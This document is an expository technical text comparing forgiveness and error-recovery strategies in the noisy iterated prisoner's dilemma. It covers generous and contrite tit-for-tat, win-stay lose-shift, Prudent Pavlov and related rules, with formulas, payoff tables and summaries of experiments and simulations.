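If two agents use the same forgiveness probability q and misperceive moves at rate ε, each cooperates with probability a = 1 − ε + εq after its partner cooperated and b = ε + (1 − ε)q after its partner defected. In the long run, each cooperates in a fraction c = b/(1 − a + b) of rounds and, with the standard payoffs, averages 1 + 3c − c² points per round. For implementation errors, the same formulas apply with a = 1 − ε and b = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

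The table uses a noise rate of 5% for cooperation and self-play. The last two columns assume no errors.

| q | Cooperation, perception errors | Cooperation, implementation errors | Points per round in self-play, perception errors | Points per round against a steady defector | Recovery time from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | never |
| 0.1 | 76% | 74% | 2.71 | 0.90 | 14.7 rounds |
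| 1/3 | 92% | 88% | 2.91 | 0.67 | 4.2 rounds |

Cooperation is lower under implementation errors partly because even an agent that always tries to cooperate succeeds only 95% of the time. With these errors, self-play yields 2.67 points at q = 0.1 and 2.86 at q = 1/3.

With any generosity above zero, less noise also means more cooperation, which isn't true of plain tit-for-tat over a long game. If perception errors fall from 5% to 1%, the cooperation rate rises from 76% to 92% for two players with q = 0.1, and from 92% to 98% for two players with q = 1/3.

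The recovery times come from following two generous players out of mutual defection. Each sees a defection and forgives with probability q, independently of the other. Both forgive with probability q², which restores cooperation at once. Exactly one forgives with probability 2q(1 − q), and the two then take turns defecting. In every round of this alternation, one player has just seen cooperation and returns it, while the other has just seen a defection and forgives it with probability q. The alternation therefore takes 1/q rounds on average to end. If E is the expected recovery time from mutual defection, then

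E = 1 + 2q(1 − q)(1/q) + (1 − q)²E, which gives E = (3 − 2q)/[q(2 − q)]

Recovery takes about twice as long if only one of the two agents is generous. With a plain tit-for-tat partner, the expected time is (3 − q)/q rounds, which is 29 at q = 0.1 and 8 at q = 1/3. Two tit-for-tat players need 40 rounds on average at 5% noise.

A single error between two cooperating players does less damage because they only end up taking turns defecting. This lasts an average of 10 rounds at q = 0.1 and 3 rounds at q = 1/3.

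Whether the higher q is worthwhile depends on the partners an agent expects to meet. In a population of only copies of the agent and steady defectors, with 5% perception errors, raising q from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.46 points a round with each copy and loses about 0.1 with each defector. This raises the agent's average score if more than about 18% of its partners are copies. Raising q from 0.1 to 1/3 gains only another 0.20 with each copy and loses about another 0.23 with each defector, so the threshold rises to just over half.

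### Waiting for a second defection

An agent can also forgive by a fixed rule instead of at random. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating against a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. The word "forgiving" usually covers both. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. An example of the opposite is a version of grim trigger that defects forever, but only after three rounds in a row with a defection.

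Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, so an isolated error causes no retaliation. At 5% noise, the chance that a player makes errors in two given rounds in a row is 1 in 400, and even then the errors normally cause just one retaliatory move. Tit-for-two-tats is therefore better than generous tit-for-tat at preventing a breakdown.

Tit-for-two-tats is worse at ending a run of mutual defection. Two such players that are already defecting on each other will continue until one cooperates by mistake, because each keeps seeing two defections in a row. That one mistake restores mutual cooperation two rounds later, whereas between tit-for-tat players it would only make them take turns defecting. The wait for such a mistake is about 10 rounds at 5% noise and about 50 at 1%. If errors can only turn cooperation into defection, as with failed uploads, it never happens.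 Generous players don't need such a mistake, because they sometimes cooperate on purpose.

The two rules also have opposite weaknesses. Against a steady defector, tit-for-two-tats loses 2 points in total without noise, while generous tit-for-tat loses q points in every round. But a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats. The partner gets 5 points when it defects and 3 when it cooperates, an average of 4, while the agent using tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. Against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the same partner averages exactly 3, no more than it would get by always cooperating. Random forgiveness is harder to exploit because the partner can't tell in advance which defection will go unpunished.

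### How people forgive when moves can fail

Fudenberg and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 384 people to see how lenient and forgiving they would be. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer introduced implementation errors by flipping each intended move with probability 1/8, a much higher error rate than most simulations use. Players were told when their own move had been flipped, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner had intended.

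The table covers the last four games each person played. "Lenient" is how often players kept cooperating after their partner first defected, and "forgiving" is how often they returned to cooperation after punishing. The last two columns give the expected points per game for two strategies, which the researchers calculated by simulating each one against the mix of strategies people seemed to be using.

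| Benefit ÷ cost | Cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving | Tit-for-two-tats | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 29.7 | 21.0 |

(For leniency at the lowest ratio, the paper's text gives 17% instead of 29%.)

Noise made people more lenient. At the highest ratio, they let a first defection pass 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when one move in sixteen failed, and 66% when one in eight failed. Forgiveness after punishment rose from 19% without errors to 47% at the lower error rate and 32% at the higher one. The researchers could not explain why both leniency and forgiveness were higher at the lower error rate. In a questionnaire, many participants wrote that they had treated a first defection as an accident.

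Conditional cooperation did much better than defection at the higher ratios, but leniency had only a small advantage over plain tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat would have earned 29.0 points per game at the highest ratio, about 2% less than tit-for-two-tats, and the two were equal at a ratio of 2. The difference was probably small because eight rounds leave little time for a feud, and because most of the other players were already lenient and one lenient player is enough to stop most feuds. Grim trigger did much worse, with 24.0 points at the highest ratio.

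Few people played anything like generous tit-for-tat. When Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for random forgiveness in their estimates, they found that most of the leniency came from rules based on more than one previous round. Other players can exploit such rules. At the two highest ratios, a strategy that defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-two-tats would have beaten every strategy in use, but it would have gained less than 1%, and nobody seems to have found it.

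Generosity can also be a matter of degree. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar had people decide in each of 53 rounds how many of 10 coins to give to a partner, to whom each coin was worth twice as much. The partner was a program that gave back either as many coins as it had last received or one more. In 8 rounds, the computer introduced an implementation error by removing two coins from a gift, and told the giver but not the receiver.

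The 184 people in the analysis gave the exact reciprocator 7.6 coins on average without noise. With noise, they gave it between 4.6 and 5.5, depending on whose gifts the computer reduced. They gave the more generous program 6.8 coins without noise and between 6.3 and 6.8 with it, so the errors did almost no harm. Without noise, the extra coin brought no benefit, and people gave the generous program slightly less than the exact reciprocator, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

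Trust may be part of the reason. People who had played against the generous program under noise rated it as kinder and less selfish than those who had played against tit-for-tat rated their partner. Klapwijk and Van Lange followed this up in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* with two more experiments in which a partner sometimes appeared less cooperative than it meant to be. Both generous and unconditionally cooperative partners preserved trust and cooperation better than tit-for-tat did. The partners in these studies did not adjust to exploitation, so the results show how people react to generosity but not how a generous agent would fare over a long period.

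### Retaliating once and then returning

A third form of forgiveness works well when agents take turns. In Zagorsky and colleagues' simulations of the alternating game, the most successful rule was Forgiver, which cooperates as long as its partner does. After the partner defects, Forgiver defects once and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Suppose X and Y both use this rule and X defects by mistake. Y retaliates once. In this model X doesn't notice its own mistake, so it sees Y's move as unprovoked and retaliates once too. Both then return to cooperation, and the episode is over by the third round. For the purpose of repair, X's mistake counts as a perception error, but the rule still works because the players don't have to agree on who defected first before they cooperate again.

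Under the same conditions as in the first section's table of scores, Forgiver scores 174.8 against a copy of itself, which is much closer to always cooperate's score than to tit-for-tat's. But its exploitation loss is 46.1 points, about half that of always cooperate and over nine times that of tit-for-tat. Against a steady defector, Forgiver cooperates in about every second round.

That loss doesn't let defectors take over if cooperation is valuable enough. A steady defector scores 148.4 against Forgiver, less than Forgiver scores against itself. Zagorsky and colleagues had all 26 strategies with at most two internal states compete from 10,000 random starting mixes, with successful strategies again becoming more common. When the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, 77% of the runs ended in a stable mixture in which Forgiver made up 83% of the population. The share of runs ending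 in a stable mixture with Forgiver rose to 90% at a ratio of 4 and 93% at a ratio of 5.

### Tournaments and evolving populations

An advantage calculated against copies and steady defectors may not hold in a more varied field. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) tested this in *When in Doubt* with a computer tournament in which noise made it hard for players to monitor each other, a form of perception error. Tit-for-tat, which had won both of Axelrod's tournaments, did rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. The tournament had only 13 entries, so the ranking depended heavily on who took part, but tit-for-tat also finished well behind the leaders in the later and much larger noisy tournaments.

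Evolutionary models test whether generosity survives when agents copy whichever strategies score well. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund found that adding generous tit-for-tat to a population of memory-one strategies greatly raised overall cooperation. They also found that cooperation in these populations can rise and fall in irregular cycles instead of settling down.

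Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a broader family, the generous zero-determinant strategies. A zero-determinant strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. If the relation favors the player who imposes it, the strategy is extortion. A generous one instead imposes

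R − (partner's payoff) = χ × [R − (own payoff)], with χ between 0 and 1

Both players get R if they cooperate throughout. If the partner defects, both fall short of R, but the generous player falls short by more. The two lose equally at χ = 1, as with tit-for-tat, while at χ = 0 the partner gets R whatever it does. In the game Stewart and Plotkin used, where a player who cooperates gives up a fixed amount and the other gains a larger one, the χ = 0 strategy is generous tit-for-tat at its upper limit.

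If payoff differences have only a weak effect on who copies whom, one of these strategies can resist any newcomer in a population of N players when χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is about one half in large populations. A defecting partner must then lose at least half as much as the generous player does. Generous tit-for-tat at its limit does not meet this condition because its partner loses nothing by defecting.

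Generous tit-for-tat meets the population condition if it forgives less often. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 100 players, q can be at most about 0.28, whereas the pairwise calculation allows up to 2/3. The lower limit is the better guide for a developer whose agents will compete with others for adoption, because the pairwise limit only ensures that a partner can't gain by defecting, while the population condition also stops a rival from spreading by doing better than the generous players around it.

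In simulations with those values, Stewart and Plotkin let populations drift through the whole range of memory-one strategies. All but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. The model has no flipped or misread moves, so the results show that generous strategies can survive competition, but not how well they repair errors. In Wu and Axelrod's comparison, which did include noise, generous tit-for-tat also did better than plain tit-for-tat.

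### Where generosity loses

Forgiving strategies do worse than always defecting when the benefit of cooperation is too small relative to its cost. In the human experiment, when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, always defect was the best strategy, with 3.7 points per game. Tit-for-two-tats would have earned 1.5 points, and always cooperate would have lost 1.2.

The limit on q explains this result. In games with a fixed cost and benefit, under implementation errors, it is

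q ≤ 1 − cost/[δ × benefit × (1 − 2ε)]

With the experiment's continuation probability and error rate, the highest safe q is 0.62 at a ratio of 4, 0.39 at 2.5 and 0.24 at 2. At 1.5 the result is slightly negative, so even tit-for-tat, which has no generosity, can't make cooperation worthwhile for its partner. More noise lowers the highest safe q while increasing the need for generosity.

Forgiver has a similar threshold. Zagorsky and colleagues calculate that defectors can't invade a population of Forgivers in a very long game if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). This threshold is about 2.05 when the noise ε is 1%, 2.3 at 5% and 2.6 at 10%. When they ran their simulation with a ratio of 2, below the threshold, the population ended up playing grim trigger in 52% of runs and reached the mixture containing Forgiver in 33%.

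Generosity also loses where errors are rare and defectors common, since forgiving a defection then loses the agent a point and seldom ends a run of mutual defection. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows that, for whole classes of strategies, imperfect monitoring creates a sharp tradeoff between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. The limit on q lets an agent choose its position on that tradeoff but doesn't remove it.

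The limit also works only on partners that respond to their payoffs. A partner whose software has hung, or whose operator has told it to stop sharing, will keep defecting whatever the agent does. An agent playing generous tit-for-tat will forgive such a partner at the same rate forever, and at q = 1/3 it loses about 33 points every 100 rounds.

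## Recovery rules that work when both agents follow them

Generous tit-for-tat can repair cooperation, but it also sometimes cooperates with partners that will never reciprocate. Other rules try to avoid this by giving both agents a fixed sequence of moves that returns them to cooperation, such as one accepted retaliation or one round of mutual defection. The sequence works only if the partner makes the matching moves, so these rules suit copies of the same agent, or agents whose developers have agreed on a rule. Some of these rules also repair only implementation errors, not misread moves.

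### Contrition and standing

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps a record of each player's standing, which is either good or bad. Sugden described the rule in 1986, and Boyd analyzed it in 1989. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, define it as follows:

1. Both players start in good standing.
2. A player that cooperates is in good standing after that round.
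3. A player that defects stays in good standing only if it was already in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. Any other defection puts it in bad standing.
4. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

*Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) quotes Boyd's own wording, which amounts to the same thing. The table follows two contrite players after Y makes an implementation error in round 2.

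| Round | X | Y | Points (X, Y) | Standing afterwards (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | good, good |
| 2 | C | D (mistake) | 0, 5 | good, bad |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 | good, good |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | good, good |

X's defection in round 3 doesn't affect its standing, because Y was in bad standing at the time. Y therefore has no reason to retaliate in round 4, although a plain tit-for-tat player would. Each player loses 1 point because of the mistake, and they are cooperating again two rounds after it.

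Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't require either player to judge intent. A partner that defects deliberately and then accepts the retaliation also gets 5 points over two rounds instead of 6, so it gains nothing by passing the defection off as a mistake.

Contrite tit-for-tat does very well against a copy of itself. With implementation errors at rate ε, a fraction 2ε/(1 + 2ε) of rounds begin with one player in good standing and the other in bad. At 5% noise that is about 9% of rounds, and each player averages 2.90 points. To do as well, two generous tit-for-tat players would have to forgive about half of all defections (q ≈ 0.5), which is far above the safe limit. Without noise, contrite tit-for-tat loses only its opening point against a steady defector, as tit-for-tat does.

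Timmermans simulated matches of two million rounds with implementation errors and got a less favorable result for contrite tit-for-tat, which did about as well as generous tit-for-tat at q = 0.2. It is unclear why the results differ. He also argued that no partner can exploit contrite tit-for-tat, and recommended it where noise is high and cooperation brings little benefit.

Contrite tit-for-tat also spreads easily among defectors. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulated populations that started with only steady defectors and had an implementation error rate of 0.1%. With the temptation payoff T raised to 5.5, 79 ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. With T lowered to 3.5, 71 did. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do poorly among defectors and need another strategy to reduce the number of defectors first.

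An agent has to store the standings as it plays, because it can't always work them out from recent moves. Boerlijst and colleagues give the example of two players who have been taking turns defecting. Only the player that started it is in bad standing when it defects, and if the first defection is no longer in memory, the remaining moves don't show which player made it.

### When the agents disagree about who is at fault

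Suppose Y cooperates in round 2 and X misreads the move as a defection. Each agent keeps its own record of the other's standing.

| Round | X | Y | Y's standing in X's record | X's standing in Y's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C (X reads D) | bad | good |
| 3 | D | C | good | bad |
| 4 | C | D | bad | good |
| 5 | D | C | good | bad |

X defects in round 3 because its record shows Y in bad standing. Y's record doesn't justify this defection, so Y retaliates in round 4. X has already marked Y as back in good standing and takes the retaliation for a new offense. Boerlijst and colleagues published a trace with the same alternating defections and an average payoff of (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points.

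If all errors are perception errors, a contrite agent plays exactly like tit-for-tat. It carries out every move correctly and defects only when its own record justifies it, so by that record it is always in good standing. It therefore defects whenever it has just read a defection and cooperates otherwise. Two contrite players, like two tit-for-tat players, average 2.25 points per round over a long game, at any noise rate.

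The same thing happens if an agent doesn't notice its own failed move, because it then treats the retaliation as unprovoked. Contrition works only if the agents share a record of who did what, and they may have to exchange messages to agree on it.

Boerlijst and colleagues introduced a harsher related rule called Remorse, which cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Remorse takes three rounds to repair an implementation error. A misreading sends two Remorse players into a repeating four-round cycle in which they average 1.75 points per round, even less than tit-for-tat players average while alternating.

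### Returning together after one bad round

Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) needs no record of standing. The agent repeats its last move if it got 5 or 3 points and switches if it got 1 or 0. As a memory-one strategy it is (1, 0, 0, 1), so the agent cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) drew attention to the rule after it did unexpectedly well in their evolutionary simulations.

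Here is how two such players respond to each type of error in round 2.

| Round | Y defects by mistake (X, Y) | X misreads Y's cooperation (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C, D | C, C |
| 3 | D, D | D, C |
| 4 | C, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, C | C, C |

After the implementation error, X receives 0 points and switches to defection, while Y receives 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation. The misreading makes X defect in round 3, and from there the players follow the same path one round later. They don't have to agree on who started the defection, because each checks only whether their moves matched in the previous round.

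Misreading the partner's move always reverses the agent's next move, as an implementation error would. Both kinds of error therefore lead to the same long-run average of 2.78 points per round at 5% noise.

Under implementation errors, a pair of win-stay, lose-shift players scores less than a contrite tit-for-tat pair because a round of mutual defection lowers their combined score so much. They lose 5 points between them after one mistake, compared with 2 for the contrite pair. The player that didn't make the mistake bears the whole loss. It gets 0 and then 1, while the other gets 5 and then 1, the same 6 points it would have got from two rounds of cooperation.

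A player can therefore defect on purpose without losing points, and even a permanent defector averages (T + P)/2 = 3 points, the same as a cooperator. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can spread among players using it, only if T + δP < R + δR. With the standard payoffs this becomes 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. If T were 4 instead of 5, any δ above 1/2 would satisfy the condition.

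Without noise, always defecting against a win-stay, lose-shift player scores the same as following that rule, but noise gives the defector an advantage. With 5% implementation errors, a steady defector averages 2.93 points, while a partner that follows the rule averages 2.78. With perception errors, the defector still averages 3 points, as it does without noise. Agents that learn from their payoffs will discover that defecting scores higher, as Mahadew and Shock's agents did.

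The joint return to cooperation also depends on simultaneous moves. If the players take turns and each compares its own last move with its partner's, one mistaken defection starts a cycle in which each defects two times out of three until another error occurs. More generally, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when errors occur and players take turns, every memory-one strategy that sustains cooperation as an equilibrium has to randomize after mutual defection, and none of them is evolutionarily stable. This result doesn't cover contrite tit-for-tat, which also uses standing. Contrite tit-for-tat works well with turn-taking, and in the alternating version of Boerlijst and colleagues' simulations, every population settled on it or something close to it.

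### Why the best rule depends on the partner

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift under implementation errors. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Once they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without being open to exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

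Calculating scores against two kinds of partner helps explain these results. The figures are the row agent's long-run points per round with 5% implementation errors. Tit-for-tat represents a partner that has not adapted to noise, and a copy of the agent represents one that has.

| Agent | With a tit-for-tat partner | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
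| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.49 | 2.90 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.78 |

With a tit-for-tat partner, a contrite agent can repair only its own mistakes. If the partner defects by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates and starts the usual alternating defections. A generous agent can end them no matter which agent made the mistake. Two contrite agents don't need this generosity, because each repairs its own mistakes.

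With the tit-for-tat partner, generosity at q = 0.1 scores only slightly more than contrition when noise is 5%. Its lead is much larger when errors are rare, because a generous agent then has time to end each alternation before the next error. At 1% noise, generosity with the same q scores 2.82 points and contrition scores 2.54.

Two good rules can also work badly together. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated that a contrite player and a win-stay, lose-shift player average only 2.33 points each, however rare implementation errors are. Each would average almost 3 with a copy of itself. After an error, the two can fall into a three-round cycle in which they never both cooperate, because the win-stay, lose-shift player ignores standing. If two developers each choose a sound recovery rule without consulting the other, their agents could do hardly better than a pair of tit-for-tat players.

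Contrite tit-for-tat and Remorse mix somewhat better, at 2.71 points each. Win-stay, lose-shift and Remorse recover fully from each other's implementation errors.

### Punishing for more than one round

Win-stay, lose-shift deters defection only weakly because one round of mutual defection is too short a punishment. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore proposed Prudent Pavlov, which waits for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. A player using it labels its own defections to count how many rounds of punishment have passed, and doesn't have to track its partner's standing.

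If one of two Prudent Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next two rounds and then cooperate. A misread move leads to the same sequence, starting one round later. Boerlijst and colleagues traced both cases and found the rule immune to either type of error.

A player that defects once now gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds instead of 9. The stability condition is 5 + δ + δ² < 3 + 3δ + 3δ², which holds for any δ above about 0.62. A permanent defector still exploits a Prudent Pavlov agent every third round, averaging 2.33 points per round to the agent's 0.67. The agent gets a third of a point less per round than it would under constant mutual defection.

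Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, generalized this approach to any length of memory. They started from three properties that a good rule should have:

- It keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation.
- Players who all use it get back to mutual cooperation within a fixed number of rounds after an error.
- If the partner defects while the agent cooperates, the agent defects for the next k rounds.

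They proved that a rule with these properties must behave like an all-or-none strategy, which cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either both players cooperated or both defected. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift, and with k = 2 it acts like Prudent Pavlov.

An all-or-none strategy deters defection if k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 1, so k = 1 meets the condition exactly and k = 2 exceeds it. Hilbe and colleagues assume implementation errors, but the strategies can repair perception errors too. After a misreading, the misled agent's defection creates a mismatch that both players can see, so both defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation together.

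Longer punishment increases the losses from every accident, and a new error during the punishment restarts the count. The table shows the effect at a 5% implementation error rate.

| Rounds of punishment (k) | Recovery time after one error | Two copies, points per round | Steady defector against it, points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (win-stay, lose-shift) | 2 rounds | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 3 rounds | 2.62 | 2.29 |
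| 3 | 4 rounds | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 6 rounds | 2.24 | 1.64 |

Two rounds of punishment are enough to make cooperation the better choice for the partner. With five rounds (k = 5), the players punish accidents for so long that they do slightly worse than two tit-for-tat players.

Generous tit-for-tat does better than the two-round rule on both of the table's payoff measures. With q = 1/4, two copies average 2.82 points at the same noise rate, and a steady defector gets about 2 against it. But the two-round rule deters defection by a wider margin. A partner who defects once loses 2 points under that rule, compared with a quarter of a point under generous tit-for-tat at q = 1/4, so defection is less likely to become profitable if the partner's payoffs or patience differ slightly from what was assumed.

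Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies that use the last two rounds, with a 1% implementation error rate. They looked for strategies that score strictly higher against a copy of themselves than any other deterministic two-round strategy scores against that copy. Eleven of these sustained cooperation. Four were equivalent to the two-round all-or-none strategy, four were equivalent to win-stay, lose-shift, and three were versions of it that wait one round before punishing.

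All of these rules depend on when each player defected, not only how often. An agent that only counts its partner's defections can't follow the rules, because it doesn't know whether both players defected in the same round.

Longer memory can also help an agent that ignores its own past moves. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out which rules based only on the partner's last n moves can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, even if the partner has a longer memory. Generous tit-for-tat is the simplest example, with n = 1. Their result covers incentives but not how fast such rules recover from errors.

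### Combining tit-for-tat with its opposite

The all-or-none strategies have to offer a steady defector some cooperation, because they return to cooperation after mutual defection, which the partner can bring about. *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) describes two-round rules without this weakness. They normally play tit-for-tat and start their recovery sequence only after an error. The same study found rules that lose one point less during recovery, but some partners can exploit them by defecting again at the last step.

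Yi and colleagues developed the idea into a simple rule for implementation errors. The agent normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own mistake, it does the opposite of its partner's last move. It goes back to tit-for-tat once both players have cooperated, or once the partner has defected twice in a row while the agent cooperated. If Y makes a mistake in round 2 and both players use this rule, the game continues like this:

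| Round | X | Y | Points (X, Y) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 | Y's mistake |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | X copies D; Y does the opposite of C |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | X copies D; Y does the opposite of D |
| 5 | C | C | 3, 3 | X copies C; Y does the opposite of D |

Y's second defection synchronizes the two players' moves again. If Y cooperated in round 3, as plain tit-for-tat requires, X's retaliation would start the usual alternation of defections. The repair takes three rounds and each player loses 3 points, so it is slower than contrition and loses more points. However, the agent only has to remember the last two rounds of moves, without keeping a separate record of standing.

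Yi and colleagues found this rule by testing the same 65,536 strategies against three requirements. A strategy had to cooperate with a copy of itself when errors are rare, exploit unconditional cooperators, and never get into a repeating sequence in which its partner earns more than it does. Four strategies passed, differing only in how they respond when both players err at once. No memory-one strategy passed. In a simulated population with all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and 1% implementation errors, the combined rule took over the population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixes.

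The rule isn't among the eleven that Hilbe and colleagues found, because they required every alternative strategy to do worse. Yi and colleagues make the weaker claim that no alternative does better as errors become very rare.

Yi and colleagues require a rule to exploit unconditional cooperators because such cooperators could otherwise spread unnoticed and then attract defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift and Prudent Pavlov also exploit them. After one mistake, an agent using any of these rules can therefore keep defecting against a partner that always cooperates until another error occurs. Contrite tit-for-tat instead returns to cooperation right away.

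Perception errors defeat the combined rule for the same reason they defeat contrition. An agent that has only misread its partner has made no mistake by its own record, so it never switches to the opposite rule and keeps playing tit-for-tat. Yi and colleagues note that cooperation still returns after a time on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the rate of implementation errors, provided misreadings are much rarer than those errors. It returns because a single implementation error by either player turns the alternation back into mutual cooperation, after a wait of about 10 rounds at 5% noise. If misreadings are the only errors, the pair does no better than two tit-for-tat players.

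### The rules compared

Recovery times in the table start from the first defection a player actually carries out, when both agents use the same rule. The times for generous tit-for-tat are averages. Where a time depends on ε, the agents have to wait for further errors of the same type. The defector's payoff is its long-run average without noise.

| Rule | Recovery from an implementation error | Recovery from a perception error | Permanent defector, points per round | What the agents must share |
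|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | about 1.5/ε rounds | about 1.5/ε rounds | 1 | Nothing |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 rounds | 3 rounds | 2.33 | Nothing; one generous agent is enough |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 rounds | about 1.5/ε rounds | 1 | The rule and an agreed record of standing |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 rounds | 2 rounds | 3 | The rule and simultaneous moves |
| Prudent Pavlov, or all-or-none with k = 2 | 3 rounds | 3 rounds | 2.33 | The rule and simultaneous moves |
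| Tit-for-tat combined with its opposite | 3 rounds | about 1.5/ε rounds | 1 | The rule, simultaneous moves and an agreed record of the last two rounds |

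## Ending settled mutual defection with an unconditional offer

Win-stay, lose-shift and the all-or-none rules lead two agents out of mutual defection only if both agents use them, while two tit-for-tat agents have to wait for errors. Either agent can end mutual defection with an unconditional offer, by cooperating one or more times without waiting for the other to go first. Whether this is worth doing depends mainly on how likely the other agent is to cooperate in return.

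### What partners do when nobody moves first

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines the best-known strategies by how likely each is to cooperate after each outcome. The table uses these definitions to show how each kind of partner behaves in mutual defection, assuming simultaneous moves and no errors.

| Partner | If the agent keeps defecting | If the agent cooperates once |
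|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects every round | Cooperates in the next round |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperates with probability q each round | Cooperates in the next round |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defects every round | Cooperates in the next two rounds |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates every second round | Cooperates in the same round, if the last round was mutual defection |
| Extortionate strategy | Defects every round | Sometimes cooperates in the next round |
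| Grim trigger | Defects every round | Keeps defecting |
| Always defect | Defects every round | Keeps defecting |

How often an extortionate partner responds to an offer by cooperating depends on how much it demands. With the standard payoffs, a partner that insists on three times the agent's gain over the mutual-defection payoff will cooperate in response to a single offer at most 7 times in 13.

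The length of the deadlock helps identify the partner's strategy. Two consecutive rounds of mutual defection rule out win-stay, lose-shift. A generous partner with q = 1/3 would go ten rounds without forgiving only 1.7% of the time. But waiting longer can't distinguish tit-for-tat from always defect, because both keep defecting for as long as the agent does. If the partner cooperated steadily before the deadlock, it isn't playing always defect, although it could be playing grim trigger.

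An agent shouldn't count on its partner to cooperate first, even if the partner follows a well-designed strategy. Murase and Baek searched all 1.84 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies that use the last three rounds. About 4.3 trillion met the three requirements that Yi and colleagues had used for two-round strategies, including that the agent must never end up behind its partner when there are no errors. All of them defect after three rounds of mutual defection, because a partner that always defects could repeatedly exploit a strategy that cooperated there.

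Two copies of such a strategy therefore leave mutual defection only when one of them cooperates by mistake. An agent that deliberately cooperates first gives up the guarantee of never falling behind its partner, and each time it cooperates while its partner defects, it falls T − S = 5 points further behind.

### One cooperative move or two

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent plans to do the same after its opening. The table compares openings of one and two cooperative moves, with the agent's move listed first in each pair.

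| Round | One offer, then copying | Agent's points | Two offers, then copying | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0 | C, D | 0 |
| 2 | D, C | 5 | C, C | 3 |
| 3 | C, D | 0 | C, C | 3 |
| 4 | D, C | 5 | C, C | 3 |

If the agent makes only one offer, in round 1, the partner cooperates in round 2, but the agent copies the partner's round 1 defection, and the two take turns defecting from then on. Each cooperative move switches only one of the two chains of copied moves described in the first section from defection to cooperation, while cooperating twice in a row switches both. The agent loses nothing by making the second offer here, because the partner is already cooperating.

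If the agents take turns instead, there is only one chain, and a single offer is enough.

Some tournament strategies have a double offer built in. One called Gradual answers its partner's nth defection with n defections, then cooperates twice whatever the partner does. Other strategies, such as slow tit-for-tat, return to cooperation only after their partner cooperates twice in a row, so a single offer isn't enough to restore cooperation with them.

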